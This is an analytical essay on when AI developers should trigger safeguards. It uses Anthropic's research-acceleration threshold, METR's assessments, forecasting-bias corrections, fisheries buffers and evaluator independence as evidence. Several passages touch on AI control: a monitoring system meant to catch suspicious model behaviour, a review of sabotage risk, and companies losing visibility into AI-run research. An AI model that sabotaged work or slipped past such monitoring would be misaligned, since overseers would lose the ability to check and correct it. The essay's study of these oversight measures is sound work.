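The answer depends partly on how one reads the policy. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress was 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate. Anthropic's pace would therefore be only about 1.6 times what it could have been without AI (1.9/1.18).

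That falls well short on a strict reading, in which AI has to double the pace by itself. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate, near the top of METR's range. On a looser reading, the total pace has to double and AI only has to be a substantial part of the cause. METR's overall estimate of about 2 then puts Anthropic at the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and did not see the redacted evidence, reads the policy roughly this way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

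The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average over 19 months, while the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If Anthropic's fastest such period was 20% faster than the 19-month average, a speed-up of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.6. This is a real possibility because the company's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow. The more of the 2025 speed-up that came from people, the higher the baseline that AI has to double.

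METR's account of the causes supports part of each reading. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

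The policy's last condition, that the trend should lead to further acceleration, looks easier to meet. METR found no clear bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop progress from speeding up further. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but most of its strongest evidence remained secret, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He thought publishing the withheld details could have helped rival companies speed up too,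 but accepted that withholding them made the assessment harder for outsiders to verify.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the acceleration to investors. It filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Zinner compared how this version and two later ones worded the warning about fast progress.

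In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. In the November version, Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The admission is direct evidence of evaluation lag, and it comes from the company best placed to see the data. The missed acceleration may well be the one that METR says began in October 2025. If so, it had been under way for about four months when Anthropic published the February report, which relied partly on the staff survey.

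On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. It had now determined that it met the threshold, and said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The amendment kept the admission and removed the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any model.

One day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's research staff. That judgement is compatible with the later statement because it concerns one model, while the later statement concerns the company's expected pace.

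The determination's appearance in a prospectus may have affected its wording. American law lets investors sue over important omissions from a prospectus, so understating a risk there can be expensive, and a company has more reason to be candid than it would in a voluntary safety report. But some investors may like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research, which would give the company a reason to declare the threshold met too soon. METR's assessment, published five days before the determination, makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented an acceleration to sell shares, but it does not show that the forecast behind the determination was right.

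### The same uncertainty under different rules

Anthropic had roughly similar reasons for doubt in both cases. The plan-writing trial did not settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous, and the private estimate in August did not settle whether progress had doubled. The biological trigger fired because the rule required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and it could not. For research, Anthropic asked whether the doubling had occurred or was expected, and the central estimate was slightly below 2, so it answered no.

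If Anthropic had applied the biological rule to research, the trigger would have fired by 14 August at the latest, because the company had by then written that a crossing was plausible. That is 88 days before the determination, or about 0.8 doublings at the recent rate. Anthropic would probably have released Opus 4 without the stricter safeguards if it had applied the research rule to biology. The laboratory trial would not have affected that decision, because its results arrived nine months later.

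But a rule based on doubt would be triggered very early for research. The upper end of METR's narrower interval is about 1.5 times its central estimate. With errors of that size, Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling once its central estimate passed about 1.4. Such an early trigger would have been hard to justify under the old policy, when automated research could have meant a pause of years. It is much easier to justify under version 3, where meeting the threshold mostly brings forward safeguards the company was already planning.

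Whether the safeguards were ready probably also mattered. In May 2025 the classifiers existed, and Anthropic could switch them on with known downsides. The safeguards for automated research were still unfinished in August 2026, so an earlier declaration would mainly have shown that the company was behind its plan.

The two capabilities also differ in how soon they leave evidence. A trial of Opus 4 could at least show what that model did for its users. An acceleration becomes visible only after several models have appeared faster than the old trend predicted, and by then the research that produced them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. The words "or expect" in the policy let Anthropic act before the trend was clear, and it relied on them in November. It could have done so in August, when it already thought its models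 were helping to sustain the faster pace.

Neither threshold has a known crossing date, so nobody can say how early or late either trigger was. Anthropic's declaration that it had crossed the research threshold was at least 118 days late if the crossing happened by 15 July, but early if progress doubles only with its next models. The biological trigger may have been a false alarm for Opus 4, although the precaution taken for it also protected the stronger models that followed.

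### After the determination

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could not describe some of the material, including the relevant forecasts. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

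The determination did not require Anthropic to stop, because the company's remaining promises to delay development depend on what its rivals have. Anthropic postponed its next main training run twenty days later, but meeting the threshold did not by itself require this under its policy.

The policy contains plans for this stage, but one of the main safeguards, monitoring all critical development work, was still unfinished on 10 November. Its target date was 52 days after the determination. The monitoring is meant to catch suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. Anthropic had warned investors of the underlying danger that, as Claude does more of the research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes".

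## Safety margins: how early to act when estimates may be too hopeful

Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November because of what it expected from future models. A developer that acts on expectations has to decide how likely a threshold crossing must be before safeguards are due. That probability depends on how much worse it is to act late than early. If the forecast is too hopeful, the developer also has to correct it.

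### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose every month that safeguards are late costs cL and every month they are early costs cE. A developer is thinking of moving the completion date back by a month. If capability has already crossed the threshold by then, the extra month costs cL, and if it has not, the extra month saves cE. With p as the chance that the crossing has happened, waiting pays as long as p × cL is smaller than (1 − p) × cE. The two are equal when:

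p = cE/(cE + cL)

The safeguards should therefore be ready on the date when the cumulative chance of a crossing reaches this fraction. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, because a newspaper seller can use the same calculation to decide how many copies to stock.

If being a month late does nine times as much harm as being a month early, safeguards should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast, the date by which there is a 1 in 10 chance that capability has crossed the threshold. Suppose the forecast is normally distributed, with a mean of 21 months (three doublings of 7 months each) and a standard deviation of 6 months. The 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at 13.3 months. If the safeguards take six months to build, work has to start by month 7.3, or earlier if the project is likely to overrun.

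The ratio of nine is only an example. Choosing a real one means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about both. Koessler and colleagues list these as value judgements that anyone setting a limit on risk has to make. The harm may also build up unevenly, since one attack in the first month could do most of it.

The ratio also depends on whose losses it counts. A company that bears only a ninth of the loss from lateness would use a ratio of one instead of nine and aim for month 21, 7.7 months later than society would want.

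### Why a cautious date may still be too late

If capability is actually doubling every 4 months, the true mean is 12 months rather than 21. Safeguards ready at 13.3 months will then be late about 59% of the time, although the planner meant to accept a 10% chance. The table shows the same calculation for other cost ratios.

| Cost of a late month relative to an early one | Chance of lateness the planner accepts | Safeguards ready in month | Real chance of lateness if the true mean is 12 |
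|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21.0 | 93% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.0 | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 13.3 | 59% |
| 19 | 5% | 11.1 | 44% |
| 99 | 1% | 7.0 | 20% |

Caution still helps a good deal. If each month early counts as a loss of 1 unit and each month late as a loss of 9, aiming for month 21 has an expected loss of about 83 units, and aiming for month 13.3 reduces it to about 30. With the correct forecast, the planner would have aimed for month 4.3, with an expected loss of about 11.

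Using a percentile protects against the uncertainty stated in the forecast, but an optimistic bias misplaces the whole distribution. To arrive at month 4.3 without correcting the bias, this planner would have needed a standard deviation of 13 months instead of 6, and the forecast gave no reason to use the larger figure.

### Correcting a forecast by past errors

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979 and suggested a remedy in the same work. Flyvbjerg later developed the remedy into reference class forecasting, a method for public projects. The planner picks a group of similar past projects, measures how far their results differed from their plans, and adjusts the new plan by the same proportion. The planner doesn't need to know why the earlier plans were wrong.

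The UK Treasury tells officials to increase their estimates to correct for optimism. The recommended increases, which it calls optimism-bias uplifts, come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects.

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
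| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Officials start from the higher figure and may reduce it only as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. AI safeguards fit best in the equipment and development category, where a six-month project would be re-estimated at 6.6 to 9.2 months. If the safeguards in the faster worked example took 9.2 months, they would be 7.1 months late instead of 3.9.

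Flyvbjerg's 2004 uplifts for British transport projects separate the correction for bias from the allowance for uncertainty. A railway planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget adds 40% to the cost estimate, and one who accepts only a 10% chance adds 68%. The first 40 points correct the typical underestimate, and the other 28 are a safety margin.

Even a corrected estimate can be much too low. In 2004, reviewers used these uplifts to raise the estimate for a planned Edinburgh tram line from £320 million to £400 million, which was meant to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014 followed a different route and cost £776 million.

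Forecasters can also check how often their past ranges contained the right answer. If a team's 80% ranges contained it only half the time, the ranges should have been 1.9 times as wide. Widening the 21-month forecast by this factor moves the completion date from 13.3 months to 6.4. If the true mean is 12 months, the chance of being late then falls from 59% to 17%.

Widening the ranges suits a team whose forecasts miss in both directions, but if nearly all the misses are in one direction, it is better to move the forecast. Applying Cotra's estimate that AI milestones in 2026 were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted would move the mean from 21 months to between 14 and 16, and the completion date to between 6.3 and 8.5 months. A team that does both may be counting the same errors twice, because some of the misses that led it to widen the ranges came from the bias that moving the forecast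 corrects.

### A thin record for AI thresholds

The best reference class for an AI threshold would be earlier forecasts of when models would cross similar thresholds, but there are few of these and nobody knows the real crossing dates. Forecasts of official decisions are the next best. Epoch AI asked forecasters about three possible increases in OpenAI's risk levels in 2025, and all three happened. If the forecasts were unbiased and the events independent, the chance of this was 12% (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.65), which is weak evidence of bias. It is weaker still because the same company made all three decisions, so they may not be independent.

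There are more forecasts of test scores, but a single advance can make many of them wrong at once, and a test score is not itself a danger. For safeguard projects, Anthropic's roadmap has seven closed goals. The earliest or latest of seven results is a poor guide to a 10% risk, because a sample needs nine cases for its most extreme one to fall, on average, at the 10% point.

The choice of reference class can also reintroduce bias. A company could compare its safeguards with solar farms, which have small overruns on average, or with nuclear power stations, which have very large ones. The Treasury avoids part of this problem by publishing its categories before officials know which answer they want.

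Developers could build a better record by retesting their old models. If today's elicitation methods draw out 1.5 times as much capability from last year's model as the original tests did, last year's estimate was too low by at least that factor. Retesting every old model would show the size of the typical error and whether it is shrinking. Developers still wouldn't know the error for their newest model, but they could apply the average correction until they do.

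### Buffers and early-warning tests

Existing frameworks mostly deal with overly hopeful estimates by acting before a model reaches the threshold. One method is a safety buffer, which triggers action a measured amount below the threshold, such as the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. Another is an early-warning test, which uses an easier task that a model should be able to do before it becomes dangerous. Google's alert thresholds work this way.

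An early-warning test can work without measuring the danger accurately. Davidson's proposal for automated research requires only that it be very implausible for a model to fail the test and still triple the pace of software progress. The test might consist of ten research tasks, and evaluators would treat a model as safe if it could not do five of them by itself. Such a test will raise false alarms, so Davidson also describes what a company should do after an alarm. It pauses, gives a few employees access to the model, and uses a randomised trial and a survey to measure the model's effect on their work. If it decides to go ahead, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would make it pause again.

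Google can also decide that an alert was premature and move the threshold, but Davidson's procedure requires the company to collect evidence first and always keep an alarm in place.

The most detailed official provisions are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs has to divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to include a safety margin that takes account of:

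- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- safeguards that may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off

These closely match the estimates of growth, present capability and safeguards in the formula for lateness. The words about historical accuracy amount to reference class forecasting, because a company whose past assessments were too hopeful should have a larger margin. But the Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

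The Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and use its best efforts to gather relevant information from models already on the market. The EU's AI Office receives the framework without redactions. METR (2025) included a section for these estimates in a template that companies can adapt.

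The Code requires a company to take appropriate measures before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" stop being acceptable. This duty should depend on the company's forecast, but the Code does not define "soon". For safeguards that take 15 months to build, "soon" would have to cover at least the next 15 months. The Code also does not say which percentile of a forecast should prompt action, so a company could plan around the middle of its range and be late half the time, even with an unbiased forecast.

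Each company must also review its framework at least every 12 months and consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would grow tenfold in that time. The Code partly allows for this by requiring lighter tests throughout a model's life, and an earlier review if the company has reason to think the framework is becoming inadequate.

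### Fish stocks as a test of margins

Fisheries managers have used estimates, triggers and buffers for decades, and there are records of the results. Scientists estimate the size of a stock from catches, surveys and assumptions about how fish grow and die. Managers then set catch limits, and they cut or close fishing if the estimate falls too low. Nobody can count the fish, but scientists later use more data to make a new estimate for the same year. The difference between the two estimates is a rough measure of the original error.

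In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared original and later estimates for 230 fish stocks, measuring each stock as a share of its largest historical size. The original estimates were 11.5% too high on average, and too high for two-thirds of the stocks. About one assessment in twelve gave more than twice the later figure.

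The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, those below a tenth of their historical maximum, where they mattered most. The original estimates for these stocks were about twice those made with 14 years of hindsight. For stocks at their maximum, the original estimates were about a fifth too low. Overfished stocks often appeared to be growing when they were not, because the estimate for the latest year was too high and those for earlier years were more accurate. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries". They calculated that 24 of the stocks had probably collapsed, while the current assessments showed 13.

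Part of this pattern could come from sorting stocks by their latest estimates. If every estimate contains random error, the stocks with the lowest latest estimates will tend to have had higher ones before. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Edgar and colleagues found similar results when they identified overfished stocks by their condition five years before the final year. They suspect technical faults or confirmation bias, in which scientists adjust a model until it agrees with what they expect. In their 2024 commentary *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly likewise concluded that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they recover.

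In 2022, however, Bi and colleagues compared different assessments of the same stocks and found little sign of bias, according to the Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*. If assessments overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, the errors can partly cancel in an average, which may explain some of the disagreement between findings. A margin based on that average would be too small for the depleted stocks.

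### Whether the buffers were large enough

Safety margins in the New England groundfish fishery were too small to make up for optimistic estimates. Managers there generally set catches to achieve at most 75% of the fishing rate that counts as overfishing. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish*, found that from 2004 boats caught on average 29% less than the targets allowed. The share of the fish they removed was still 151% above its target, mainly because there were far fewer fish than the assessments had indicated.

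A buffer of 75% can absorb an overestimate of up to 33% (1/0.75), but the assessments behind the 2004–2012 targets overestimated stocks by 82% on average. Neither of two standard measures of the uncertainty reported in the assessments explained more than 3% of the variation in the actual errors. The 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod looked fairly consistent by one of these measures but overestimated the stock by 293%.

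The default buffer on the US West Coast was much smaller. *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) gives the underlying numbers for the best-studied stocks.

The 2019 document uses 0.36 as the standard deviation of the estimate's logarithm and allows a 45% chance of setting the catch above the true limit. Together, these figures put the catch 4.4% below the estimated limit. By the cost-ratio rule, a 45% chance makes sense only if overfishing is about 1.2 times as harmful as an equal amount of underfishing. A 10% chance would have required a 37% cut.

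Scientists later found that 0.36 was probably too low. *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management* (2019) remeasured the uncertainty in the limits themselves and got values from 0.436 to 0.562, depending on the method. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Report on Phased-In Approaches to Changing Harvest Limits* (2019), the regional council adopted larger values, which also grow with time since the last assessment. But at a 45% accepted chance of error, even 0.562 gives a cut of only 6.8%. The accepted chance of error affects the buffer far more than the measured uncertainty does.

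A small buffer may be adequate if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, and Wiedenmann and Jensen note that an earlier analysis of West Coast stocks found no frequent overestimates. But even moderate selective checking would make the buffer too small. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, considers how the choice and review of assessments can introduce unintended bias. As an illustration, suppose officials replace every assessment that falls below the true value with a new one and keep the rest. With a standard deviation of 0.36, the typical estimate would be about 15% too high, more than three times the buffer.

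Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, tried 378 combinations of changes to the New England rules on the historical data. One change reduced each stock estimate to correct for the average error in recent estimates. Another held the catch fixed between assessments instead of relying on projected growth. Neither was enough alone for most stocks, but together they greatly reduced overfishing. Combining either with a rule that lowered the fishing rate as a stock shrank also worked well.

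Simulations support the same conclusion. *Executive Summary of Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules*, a 2021 draft by Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues, compared four catch rules, including one based on an accepted chance of overfishing. When the assessment model was wrong about how fish died or reproduced, the long-term condition of the stock depended more on that mistake than on the choice of rule.

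Unlike fisheries managers, AI developers cannot compare hundreds of thresholds or use later assessments to find out when a model crossed one. The New England results are still a good reason to doubt that a single fixed buffer will cover an unmeasured bias, especially if developers base the buffer's size on the uncertainty that evaluators report about their own tests.

### What false alarms cost

An early trigger delays useful products, uses staff and computing power, and may block legitimate research. These losses vary widely between safeguards. An updated version of Anthropic's prototype classifiers refused only slightly more ordinary requests and needed about a quarter more computing power, while a pause would stop a company's main work.

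Early action can also make up for its initial losses later. Wiedenmann and Jensen estimated that hitting the fishing targets exactly would have reduced the catch of nine stocks by 45% in 2004, a loss of $54 million. By 2014, the catch would have been 120% larger and worth $87 million more. Most of the total gain would have come from one haddock stock, however. Fish left in the sea can also breed, while the benefits of a delayed AI model do not grow in the same way, so the comparison probably understates the losses from acting early with AI.

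False alarms may also weaken the response to later alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false warnings. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat roads before a possible frost. Modest changes in the number of false alarms had little effect on their decisions, but people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

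AI companies could therefore limit the damage by saying how likely they think it is that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold, so a later finding that it was below the threshold would not have contradicted the company. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had given a probability.

Even a well-set margin will look wasteful. In the original example, with an unbiased forecast, the safeguards would be early nine times in ten, and in those cases they would be almost nine months early on average. Managers who see this repeatedly may conclude that the margin is too large, even though it is working as intended. Fisheries managers face similar pressure. After the West Coast council adopted larger uncertainty values, the fisheries service looked at ways to phase in the resulting changes to catch limits. Edgar and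 colleagues describe a ratchet in which pressure to choose the most hopeful estimate lets a fish stock decline a little further each time.

The cost-ratio rule should include loss of trust in cE, the cost of an early month. If loss of trust tripled cE, the ratio would fall from nine to three and the completion date would move from month 13.3 to month 17.

### The case for smaller margins

Safety margins can compound without anyone noticing. If evaluators choose a cautious test, the safety team adds a buffer, the board adds another, and each lowers the trigger by a factor of 1.5, the trigger fires at less than a third of the threshold. That gives 6.3 months of extra warning at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 12.3 months at a doubling time of 7. A developer can avoid counting the same uncertainty three times by stating one overall margin and what each part of it is for.

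Modest buffers may also be enough when the underlying model is sound. In the simulations in *An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules*, they generally limited overfishing. Larger buffers gave the fishery similar long-term benefits, with bigger stocks and faster recovery, so the extra caution sacrificed little there either.

Correcting a forecast for bias can be a mistake if the forecast was accurate. Suppose a planner divides the 21-month forecast by 1.5 and aims for month 6.3 instead of 13.3. If the original forecast was accurate, the expected loss rises from 10.5 units to 14.8. If the true mean was 12 months, it falls from 29.7 to 11.2. The correction is worthwhile if the planner sees more than about a 19% chance that the forecast is this badly biased. That threshold rises to about 28% if a month late is only three times as bad as a month early.

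By this standard, the forecasting record probably justifies a correction for hacking and automated research, but less clearly for laboratory work with biological weapons.

The strongest reason for a smaller margin is the burden that the particular safeguard imposes. Under the same forecast, a filter should be ready in month 7 if being late is 99 times as bad as being early, while a pause should begin in month 17 if being late is three times as bad. A company could therefore switch on less burdensome, reversible safeguards at the first credible warning and use the following months to test whether it needs the more burdensome ones. It would still have to start early on anything slow to build, such as security against states, because it could not wait for the test results before starting a 15-month project.

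## Who makes the estimate, and what happens when nobody can be sure

A safety margin works only if whoever judges the evidence admits that a model has reached it. Companies and governments can make a trigger depend less on that person's judgment by changing who has to prove what, bringing in outsiders, tying the trigger to something easier to measure than danger, or scoring estimates for accuracy afterwards.

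### Making the developer prove safety

Under a reversed burden of proof, safeguards apply unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model required them. The rule prevents a company from skipping safeguards because the risk is uncertain. It also gives the company a reason to test well, since a weak test would leave the safeguards in place, whereas it would help the company avoid them if someone had to prove the model dangerous.

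American drug law shows why the default matters. From 1938 a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received the application for the sedative thalidomide in 1960. She kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days, until reports arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. If she had done nothing, the manufacturer could have started selling it. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, and manufacturers have needed the agency's approval ever since.

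Reversing the burden of proof does not correct a biased estimate. Suppose capability doubles every 3.6 months, and the error in a capability estimate has a standard deviation of one doubling. A trigger that fires when the threshold has more likely than not been crossed will be on time on average. A reversed trigger, which fires unless the developer can put the chance of a crossing below 5%, will be 5.9 months (1.64 doublings) early on average. If evaluators also underestimate capability by a factor of 1.5, both triggers fire 2.1 months later. The reversed trigger then gives 3.8 months of warning, which is too little for safeguards that take six months to build.

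A developer can also defeat the rule by accepting a weak proof or changing what it has to prove. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such updates can be improvements, but a company that writes both the threshold and the proof can adjust either one to match the other.

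Someone other than the developer therefore has to be able to reject the proof. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Nothing in Anthropic's policy depended on METR's finding. If Anthropic had carried the burden of proof and METR had been the judge, that finding would have triggered safeguards.

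Some people who want slower AI development doubt that this design can work yet. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. The group prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. It still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, because it trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interests.

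### Outside estimators and their terms

An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low estimate because it has no product to delay, but it needs the company's permission to see the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. But it uses model access and tokens (units of model use) that companies provide, and it could not do this work without their cooperation.

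METR's terms changed several times between October 2025 and November 2026:

| Work | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Keep its answers to METR's checklist private | Read the full report and judge the redactions in public |
| Pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Leave without public notice; redact or anonymise its information | Publish without the companies' approval |
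| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, 20 October 2026 (older terms) | Veto the review or redact any part | Disclose these terms |
| Access for embedded staff, announced 15 October 2026 | Redact within set categories, and decide what belongs in them | Publish findings without a veto |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that it had done so, and whether findings depended on it |

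In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage and judged the redactions to be small and reasonable. An earlier draft of the review had raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version raised 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. When a company corrects its report before publication, readers cannot tell how optimistic the original was, but an outside reviewer's count of issues, like METR's, gives them a hint.

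In the spring pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR let companies leave silently and seldom pushed back on redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a company that disliked METR's private findings could have left, and the published report would have covered only the others.

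The October 2026 arrangement removed the veto. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But deeper access has not made the evidence more public, since Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment. The conflict between publishing evidence and keeping it from rivals will be hard to avoid for the research threshold, which depends on evidence about how fast a company is progressing and why. That is also the evidence its rivals would most like to have.

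Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Outsiders now have to trust METR's estimate instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but METR can be wrong too.

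Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks people are talking about audits too early. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Until that changes, an auditor's verdict is mostly another expert opinion, and others can improve on it only if they can see the evidence.

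Who appoints and pays an outside estimator can matter as much as what the estimator can see. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random rechecks. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

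Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Unlike METR, those examiners have legal authority and do not need the bank's consent. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found the New York Fed's supervisors too deferential to banks. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years might also come to share their optimism.

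Outside review also takes time. Waiting for a review like METR's assessment of research speed before each trigger decision would remove some bias but delay the decision by eleven weeks, or 0.7 doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### Letting any one of several estimators fire the trigger

Suppose three estimators each have a 40% chance of missing a real crossing and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can fire the trigger and their errors are independent, the trigger misses only 6.4% of crossings (0.4³), but the chance of a false alarm rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). If they share a bias, they tend to miss the same crossings, and the chance that all three miss stays close to 40%.

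| Who has to agree | Crossings missed, independent errors | Crossings missed, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single estimator | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 6.4% | 40% | 27% |
| Two of three | 35% | 40% | 2.8% |
| All three | 78% | 40% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority of a committee to agree that a threshold has been crossed does little to prevent missed crossings, and requiring unanimity is much worse than relying on a single estimator. Engineers often choose two-out-of-three voting for nuclear reactor shutdowns, where the sensors rarely miss a fault and a needless shutdown is expensive. Estimators of AI risk miss crossings much more often than those sensors miss faults, which favours letting any one estimator trigger the commitment.

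Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how likely a crossing is. If there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and estimators' errors are independent, switching from one estimator to three, any one of whom can trigger the commitment, is worthwhile when a missed crossing is at least 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The worst case is when the estimators share a blind spot but make separate random mistakes, because the developer then gets all the extra false alarms and hardly any extra protection.

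Real estimators probably fall in between. If they all make the same mistake half the time and are independent otherwise, they miss 23% of crossings. Estimators who use the same questions, or read the same internal memo, will miss closer to 40%. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has complained that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Under an any-one rule, inconsistent methods are partly an advantage, because an evaluator who tests a model with better surrounding software, for instance, may find an ability that the others missed.

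An estimator who knows that two others are watching may also feel less responsible and wait for stronger evidence. If each of the three relaxes until it misses 74% of crossings, together they miss about 40% (0.74³ ≈ 0.4), which is no better than the original single estimator. Asking each to write down a probability before hearing from the others would help prevent this. A company could also defeat the rule by choosing all three estimators itself and not rehiring one that reports a crossing.

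Anthropic already works with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It therefore has several outside estimators, but none of them can declare that a trigger has been reached.

### Compute limits and fixed dates

Another approach is to use a quantity that nobody needs to argue about. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

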